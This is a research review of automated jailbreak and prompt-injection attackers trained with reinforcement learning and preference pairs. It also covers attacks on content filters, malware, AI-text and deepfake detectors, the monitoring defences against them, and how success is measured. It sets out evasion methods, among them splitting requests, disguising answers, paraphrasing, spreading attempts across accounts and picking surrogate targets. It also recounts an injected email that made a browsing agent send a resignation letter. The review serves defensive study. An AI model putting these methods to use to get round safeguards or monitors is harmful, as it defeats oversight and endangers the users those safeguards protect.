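If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one of four prompts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful prompt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update makes the tokens of the successful prompt more likely and those of the others less likely. Most systems also penalise the attacker for drifting too far from the original language model, which helps keep the prompts readable.

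When every prompt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If 1% of prompts work, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training the attacker first against weakened copies of the target and then against progressively stronger ones. When they trained it against the full-strength target from the start, the reward did not rise steadily.

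Another solution is a graded reward, which gives near misses some credit. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) compared graded and all-or-nothing rewards for a small network that chooses how a separate language model should rewrite a prompt. They name graded rewards as one of the main causes of success, but their results are mixed. The graded reward did slightly better on two Llama models (36.8% against 32.4%, and 35.2% against 31.4%) and much worse on Qwen3-4B (46.4% against 63.1%). Once they added content filters, it did better in every combination. Graded rewards may matter mainly when successes are rare, which would explain this pattern. Their reward measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer, so on an easy target it may have steered the attacker away from real successes.

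Preference optimisation replaces the reward with pairs of prompts for the same request, one that drew a harmful answer (*p*⁺) and one that did not (*p*⁻). In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · [log(*A*(*p*⁺) / *A*₀(*p*⁺)) − log(*A*(*p*⁻) / *A*₀(*p*⁻))])

Here *A*₀ is the attacker before training, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the attacker close to *A*₀. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.59 with β at 0.15. Training can reuse the same pairs many times, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs new answers from the target as the attacker changes.

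Training can greatly improve an attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-14B to attack GPT-4.1. With one prompt per request, the attacker's success rate on HarmBench rose from 33% to 79.5%. In conversations of up to five turns, it rose from 60% to 91%, and the same attacker succeeded 82–93% of the time against three smaller models that it had not trained against. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its safety training removed and no attack training reached only 55% in conversations, slightly below the ordinary model's 60%. Being willing to attack evidently does not make a model good at it, although some safety-trained models must first overcome their own refusals. A newer reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, started at 0.5% and reached 71% after training that also rewarded it for keeping to the task in its reasoning.

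### Collapse onto a few prompts

An attacker trained only to succeed tends to end up writing nearly the same prompt over and over. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the attacker finds a few prompts that work, each update makes it more likely to repeat them, and the reward does not favour untried prompts that would work equally well. This hardly matters to someone who wants a single jailbreak, but a developer who wants to find and fix many weaknesses ends up running nearly the same test thousands of times.

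Simple remedies for repetitive prompts don't work well. Hong and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which made the prompts more varied but less effective. They also tried picking tokens more randomly, which helped only a little because an attacker can vary its wording at random and still repeat the same few ideas.

They therefore added two rewards for novelty. One is higher when a prompt shares fewer word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. The other uses embeddings and is higher when the prompt's meaning is less similar to theirs. Repeating a prompt lowers its novelty rewards, which pushes the attacker to try different ones. The prompts became more varied without becoming less effective, and they became more effective against models trained to follow instructions.

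Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with only 137 million weights, as the attacker and found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic from a chat version of Llama-2. The examples they print are mild. One reply states that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences, which the classifier rated 88% likely to be toxic. The attack probably exploited mistakes in the classifier as well as weaknesses in Llama-2.

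Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build in variety from the start. A language model first produces thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker is given one goal and an example prompt, and gets a higher reward if it stays close to the example. In the fuller version, it makes several attempts per goal, and each new prompt gets a higher reward the less it resembles the earlier ones. The program multiplies these rewards together, so the attacker can't make up for neglecting one by doing well on another.

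A change of topic could make two prompts look different even if they use the same trick. To prevent this, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compare only what is left, which they call style. They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 on GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, a diversity of 0 means that the prompts are identical:

| Training | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
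|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, several attempts, new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The success rates come from a general moderation classifier and don't show whether the attacker achieved the goal it was given. Judged by yes-or-no questions specific to each goal, the attacker trained on separate goals succeeded only 15% of the time, and the attackers that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to elicit any harmful answer, whether or not it met the goal. The diversity scores are also imperfect, since the prompts from attackers trained with novelty rewards looked fairly uniform to human readers. When Beutel and colleagues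 counted only the best of ten attempts, the collapsed attacker and the more varied ones all reached 100%.

Guo and colleagues train their attacker for variety before success. It first learns to imitate 2,000 existing jailbreaks, then to write prompts that stay on topic and differ from one another. In the last stage it trains against the target, and a prompt that works gets a bonus for being different. The success rate averaged about 65% over eight models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the other attacks. Without the imitation stage, the average fell to 56% and the prompts became less varied, presumably because a model that starts with few kinds of jailbreak is more likely to settle on the first one that works.

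In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers still collapsed to a narrow set of framings. Two recent remedies, which try to keep the choice of individual tokens from becoming too predictable, did not solve this. One made the prompts slightly more varied but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording.

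Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety in an attacker's prompts by comparing the average distance between prompts for the same request before and after training. In three runs, the attacker and target were trained alternately. After 24 updates, the attackers retained 61–63% of their original variety, while their first-attempt success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so a short test could have missed the loss.

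In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava then investigated why attackers lose variety during training. An attacker facing a frozen target narrowed sooner, keeping 50% of its variety after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target was also training. This is evidence against the explanation that the target learns to block most attacks and leaves only a few that still work. Prompts that resembled the previous round's successes worked 10–15 percentage points more often than prompts that resembled its failures. Some kinds of prompt therefore seem to work better, and rewarding only success seems to make the attacker produce more and more of them. Tava ran each condition only once, and the comparison doesn't prove that the reward is the cause.

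### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

The strongest published case for preference pairs is Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues introduced in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. Its attacker is LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. An earlier attack called Inpainting gives such a model the kind of answer the attacker wants and has it fill in a prompt that might have come before that answer. IHO starts with this method and trains the model on the results. It needs no hand-written instructions about strategy. Its prompts are all 32 tokens long; longer prompts took much more computation and did not work consistently better.

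In each training cycle, the attacker writes prompts for the training requests, the target answers them, and a judge model called StrongREJECT rates each answer. For each request, the program pairs the highest-rated prompts with the lowest-rated ones, leaving out any of the higher-rated prompts whose rating is still too low. The attacker trains on these pairs until its average rating stops improving, then writes new prompts for the next cycle. The new prompts can succeed on requests where the earlier version failed.

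In smaller tests on single requests, about 16 pairs were enough, and adding more made little difference. The low-rated prompts in the first cycle are often empty or gibberish, so part of the early improvement comes from the attacker learning to write coherent text rather than better jailbreaks.

Limbach and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 60 for training and 40 for testing. They counted an attack as successful on a request if at least one of 512 attempts drew an answer that StrongREJECT rated above 0.8. They compared IHO with seven attacks: GCG, AmpleGCG, two versions of PAIR, Jailbreak-R1, Inpainting, and Best-of-N, which relies on repeated sampling. All had the same 512-attempt limit except standard PAIR, which makes fewer attempts.

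The targets included ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models and three hardened versions of Llama-3. Circuit Breakers retrains a model so that its internal activity goes off course when it begins to produce something harmful. The other two use adversarial training that changes the numbers inside the model instead of the words of the prompt. For two targets, the researchers also added a detector, a content filter that checks both prompts and answers. The table compares IHO with whichever other attack did best on each target:

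| Target | Best other attack, training requests | IHO, training requests | Best other attack, new requests | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 38% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama-3 8B | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
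| Latent adversarial training | 22% | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 42% | 57% | 45% | 53% |

IHO's advantage is small on the undefended models, and Jailbreak-R1 beat it on one of them. Its advantage is large against Circuit Breakers, where its success rate was 62% and no other attack exceeded 32%. The detector cut IHO's rate to 35%, but hurt the other attacks even more. GCG could not run with a detector in place because it needs gradients. IHO needs no change because it learns only from the whole system's final output.

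On several targets, IHO did better on the new requests than on its training requests. The new ones were probably a little easier, since the other attacks often did better on them too. There were only 40 new requests, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and IHO's lead over Jailbreak-R1 on the two adversarially trained models is about three requests.

For the new requests, the limit of 512 attempts also doesn't count the queries IHO had already made to the same target while training on the other 60. An attacker who wants only a few jailbreaks would have to count those queries too. In one comparison, the trained attacker succeeded on more requests with 100 attempts than any other method did with 500.

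IHO also trains against the judge that scores it, so some of its gains could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The improvement held under a second judge model, and human labelling lowered the estimated success rates but left IHO ahead.

IHO does not reward variety and avoids collapse mainly by changing the attacker only a little. When Limbach and colleagues increased the training step size tenfold, the prompts became much more alike, whatever the value of β, which controls how strongly the attacker is held near its starting point.

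A trained attacker can also work on models it wasn't trained against. Transfer was best between models of similar robustness, and an attacker trained against one strong defence often worked against another. Attackers trained on weakly defended models were ineffective against strongly defended ones. Those trained on strongly defended models also lost effectiveness against weakly defended ones, probably because they had learned to get around defences that the weaker models lacked. Someone choosing a surrogate model to train against would therefore do better to match the target's level of defence than to pick the most strongly defended model available.

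Limbach and colleagues ran their last test on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model that they reached through its public interface, with a content filter whose workings they did not know. With 128 attempts per request, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% of requests and Inpainting on 27.5%. IHO reached 85% after training on GLM and 92.5% after training only on Qwen2.5-32B. Limbach and colleagues suggest that Qwen was the better training target because it gave harmful answers more often at the start, so the attacker had more successes to learn from. Kurakin and colleagues found the related GLM-5.3 very easy to divert with prompt injection, so the result may not carry over to better-defended services.

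### Developers' own attackers

Outside researchers can't easily repeat that test on every commercial model. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming. The researchers left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. Developers can attack their own models without these obstacles and use the successful attacks as training data.

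OpenAI had already published one such project, by Beutel and colleagues. Besides jailbreaks, they trained attackers to write prompt injections for web pages and the output of software tools. The goals were mostly harmless, such as making GPT-4 Turbo include a certain phrase or answer in a certain style. No general classifier can recognise success at such varied tasks, so the success reward was based entirely on a yes-or-no question specific to each goal. The method worked better on prompt injections than on jailbreaks. Success on new goals rose from 2% without training to 32% with single attempts and 42% with several, while the prompts remained almost as varied.

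*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes an attacker built for a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. According to ITPro, OpenAI trained the attacker "end-to-end with reinforcement learning", so that it learns from its own successes and failures. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still succeed.

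OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the attacker placed an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the agent later went through the inbox during a routine task, it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the next version of Atlas against such attacks, but it also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

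The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it worked or how much the update helped. An outsider would need success rates from before and after the update, including rates for a new attacker trained against the updated agent. Knowing how varied the attacks are would also help, because an attacker that has collapsed to a few tricks gives the agent practice against only those.

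Developers don't always need to train the attacker. The agent swarms that Kurakin and colleagues ran against Gemini models avoid the collapse caused by training on success alone, though a shared library of strategies could conceivably also narrow the search. The swarms also let a developer switch to a more capable attacker model without a new training run.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much a model gains from training against such an attacker. They alternated between training Qwen2.5-7B and the 14B attacker, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests. The share of HarmBench prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suspect the drop was smaller because the practice attacks varied too little. AdvGame, an earlier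 system that trains both sides on preference pairs, reduced the DAN figure to 10.3%. Each system refused more harmless requests than the other in one of two tests, so neither was clearly better at answering them.

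## Attacks on content filters and detectors

A developer can protect a language model with a content filter as well as by training it to resist attacks. Similar classifiers look for malware, chatbot-written essays and faked photographs. Most of them give the attacker only a yes or no, and the attacker has to alter the input without destroying its function. For example, a program that gets past a malware scanner still has to run, and a reworded essay still has to make the same points.

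When a filter protects a language model, a prompt must both pass the filter and get the model to answer. Suppose 10% of an attacker's prompts would pass the filter and 20% would get the model to answer. If these outcomes were independent, 2% of the prompts would do both. The real share may be lower, since disguising a request to get it past the filter can also make it harder for the model to interpret.

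### Malware detectors

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, a generator that learns to disguise malware using only a detector's verdicts. The detectors in the tests represented each program as a list of 160 ones and zeros showing which system functions it called. The generator received a malicious program's list, along with ten random numbers for variety, and chose functions to add. It could not remove any, because that might break the program.

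Hu and Tan trained the generator against a surrogate of the detector, updating the two in turn, as Xiao and colleagues later did with AdvGAN. Six kinds of detector caught 92–96% of the unaltered malware in the test set but at most 0.2% of the altered versions. When the detector and MalGAN had trained on different programs, the highest detection rate was 2.1%. One of the detectors still caught 91% of the malware altered by an older gradient attack that used a fixed surrogate.

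Hu and Tan then retrained that detector on the altered malware, and it caught every sample. They trained MalGAN for one more pass through its training data, and detection fell back to zero. The same thing happened in all ten rounds they tried. They concluded that machine-learning detectors could hardly work against such an attacker, because a security company needs time to collect and label new samples.

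That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment altered lists of functions rather than working programs, and it assumed that the attacker knew which functions the detector checked and could get each new version of the detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) rebuilt MalGAN and suggested ways to make its training more stable. Hu and Tan had also noticed that the training was unstable.

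### Detectors of AI-written text

An attacker can sometimes evade a detector without seeing its verdicts. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion weights. They used novels that had been translated into English more than once, treating two translations of the same paragraph as paraphrases of each other. The user can set how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the text.

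DIPPER works because most detectors examine wording rather than meaning. Watermarking, for example, slightly raises the probability of certain tokens as a language model generates text, and the detector counts those tokens. DetectGPT checks whether a language model assigns a text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, which tends to be true of AI-written text. Paraphrasing disturbs both patterns.

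Krishna and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of human-written texts, then tested it on passages by GPT-2. One round of heavy paraphrasing reduced the share that DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, and the share that the watermark detector caught from 100% to 57.2%. By an automatic measure, 94.3% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. OpenAI's classifier caught only 21.6% of the passages even before paraphrasing, and 14.8% afterwards. Another detector, RankGen, caught more of the paraphrased passages (28.5%) than of the originals (13.5%).

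Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the company running a language model stores everything the model writes. Anyone with a suspicious text can then search the records for a passage with the same meaning, even if the wording differs. In a database of 15 million passages, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style ones, with 1% false alarms. Sadasivan and colleagues had argued that even the best possible detector would do little better than chance once AI text closely resembles human text. Krishna and colleagues replied that their search doesn't depend on any difference between the two.

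The search depends on companies keeping every output and letting others search the stored text. It can't cover text from an open model that someone runs on their own computer. Researchers have since used DIPPER to test how well new detectors withstand paraphrasing.

### Deepfake detectors

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had seemed unusually general. Its developers had trained it on fakes from one image generator, but it also recognised fakes from ten others, even after blurring or compression. Carlini and Farid measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

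In "Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks" (2020), Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked a neural network that detects synthetic images. With access to the detector's weights, they reduced its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 by changing pixels by at most one brightness level out of 255. Changing 1% of the pixels in this way was enough to get half of the fakes accepted as real. Without the weights, they trained a weaker detector of their own, altered images to fool it, and used those images against the target, which lowered the target's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the fakes as more likely to be real than the real photographs.

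Fooling the detector took changes only about a tenth as large as those needed to fool an ImageNet classifier of the same design. The average change that fooled the detector had a grid pattern matching the blocks used in JPEG compression, so Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had partly learned a compression artefact in its training data.

They also doubted that a real forger would need these attacks. Someone who wants a fake profile picture can use any convincing face, so if the detector catches 90% of fakes, the forger has to upload ten on average to get one through. A fact-checker who examines a picture long after it was posted may know the forger's methods by then, but a false post on social media does most of its damage within hours.

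Later work extended these attacks to other detectors, although *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) notes that this work had not covered the more modern detectors. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* presents a more recent example, a reusable attack model.

### Filters trained from written rules

Filters around language models have been tested more thoroughly, at least at Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that draw detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because a non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

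The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of every kind on the list. Other programs translate, paraphrase and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an attacker model adds new jailbreaks. The classifiers train on all of this and on ordinary harmless messages. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the list and generate new training data.

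Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to read the user's message and another to read the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but some harmful text may appear before the system stops it.

Participants in the first test could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

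That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations that increase could have been chance. Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to make a version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It withstood the attacks for five days, but four participants eventually got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have had, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

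### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two general weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the question. Such tricks often make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The second loss is much smaller, so an attacker might well find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

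An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the two classifiers. It was more robust but took 50% more computation than the pair. To reduce computation, a smaller classifier was added in front of it. This one reads everything and passes anything suspicious to the larger one, so its false alarms use some computation but don't cause refusals.

Suppose the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes 10% of exchanges on to it, which is roughly what they measured. The average compute is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the large classifier on everything would use. The small classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that, so it was the part to replace.

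The replacement is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each token. If ψ is the list of these numbers, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

*p* = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*)

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the total to a probability. The language model has to compute ψ anyway, so the only extra work for the probe is the weighted sum. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the sum takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

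Probes are difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, then give the most weight in training to the places where the averaged score is highest. The probe receives little penalty for rating the opening as harmless if it scores the harmful part highly, but a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm.

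On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the best probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The saved jailbreaks don't test this claim, because the people who wrote them were probably not trying to fool a probe.

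### What 1,700 hours of testing found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model made a checklist of details found in an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points on the checklist as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers called an attack that succeeded on more than five questions a "high-risk vulnerability".

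| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative computation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

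Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's score. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and must have worked on six or seven questions. But Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak requires success only on the vast majority of questions, so an attack that works on seven out of eight is arguably universal.

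The savings in computation are clearly large, but the evidence that each version was safer than the last is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The bounties and half of the questions also changed over time. A jailbreak could also exist even if no participant won a bounty. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

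Automation also makes hours of human effort a less useful measure of a filter's strength, because a filter that withstands human attackers for 1,700 hours may not withstand a program for long. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission on each of eight questions, against each of three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties for human attackers had run for weeks or months. The comparison doesn't show how many of the answers it obtained would have been useful to someone making a weapon.

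Developers can respond quickly to a known jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases at blocking the jailbreak that prompted US export controls on the models. That figure applies to one known technique. A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering.

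### The cost of false alarms

Lowering the threshold would make any of these filters stricter, but the filter would then block more harmless exchanges. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% blocks 10,000 of every million harmless exchanges, and one with a rate of 0.05% blocks 500.

The difference matters more when real attacks are rare. Suppose there are 100 harmful exchanges among the million harmless ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it blocks 10,095 exchanges, fewer than 1% of them harmful. With a 0.05% rate, it blocks 595, and 16% are harmful. The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI-written text, and Krishna and colleagues thought even 1% was probably too high in practice. At that rate, a teacher who checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students.

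Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate by running their final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but much of that drop came before the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original system, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions in between. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists probably see more than their share of refusals.

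A higher false-alarm rate is easier to accept when a flag doesn't block anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for possible misuse just after replying and assign the conversation a priority for human review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Users don't notice the assessment, and reviewers can start with the highest-priority conversations. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both miss.

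### Monitoring across queries

A filter that judges each exchange separately gives an attacker unlimited tries. Carlini and Farid's forger, who uploads ten fakes to get one accepted, succeeds only because nobody reacts to the nine rejections. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated attack got past leading filters but triggered many flags in the process. The paper therefore recommends monitoring across many queries in addition to judging each one.

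Counting each user's flags can separate attackers from ordinary users far better than any single decision by the filter. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 messages and each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. The user would get half a flag on average, and the chance of five or more is less than 1 in 5,000. An attacker sending as many messages who triggers the filter on one in ten would collect about 100 flags.

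Real flags are less evenly spread. A toxicologist might set off the same filter every week for legitimate reasons, so a high count is a better reason to investigate than to ban someone automatically. Attackers can also divide their attempts among many accounts so that each gets only a few flags. In 2025, after the public test, Anthropic suggested investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. By January 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human involvement, beginning with cyberattacks.

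Counting flags by account doesn't help when the attacker can run the filter privately. The coding agents that attacked OpenAI's open safeguard model had its weights, so their failed attempts would not have appeared in a company's logs. Nasr and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on four prompt injection detectors. In a prompt injection, the flagged account may belong to an innocent user whose assistant has read a poisoned web page, so the developer would have to trace the flags to the page instead.

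## How attack success is judged and miscounted

A program can score an attack on an image classifier by comparing the classifier's answer with the picture's recorded label. A jailbroken model's answer has no such label, so a judge has to decide whether it is harmful, specific and correct. Few people have the expertise to check whether instructions for something dangerous would work.

Early papers mostly searched for standard refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one such result, a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

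Their remedy was the StrongREJECT judge. A language model decides whether the target refused (1 or 0), then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing useful scores 0, the same as a refusal.

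Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were too high by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). StrongREJECT's scores were too high by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. However, StrongREJECT's formula has no term for correctness, so it can give a high score to an answer that is convincing but wrong.

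A high success rate is also poor evidence about safety when the test requests are not clearly forbidden. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a collection of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

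### What the number of attempts does

An attack that works 2% of the time has an 86.7% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Both figures accurately describe the attack, and papers have called each of them the attack success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that credited one attack on Llama-2 with an 89% success rate and GCG with 31%, but the first attack had 392 tries per request and GCG had one. They then sent requests without any jailbreak to a smaller Llama-2 model 50 times each, with the software set to pick tokens very randomly. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack should clearly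 have to beat repeating the plain request.

In practice, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated tries than the 2% example suggests. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that randomly changes a request's letters and keeps sending new versions until one works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when asked once without changes. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. If every request had the same chance of success, 41% after 100 tries would imply 99.5% after 1,000. The real rate rises more slowly because the attack succeeds on the easy requests early, and the remaining ones are harder.

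Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described the growth well:

−log(success rate) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

Here *N* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each target. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the final success rate, after up to 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The researchers checked every flagged answer by hand, though they counted partial help as a success. When they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

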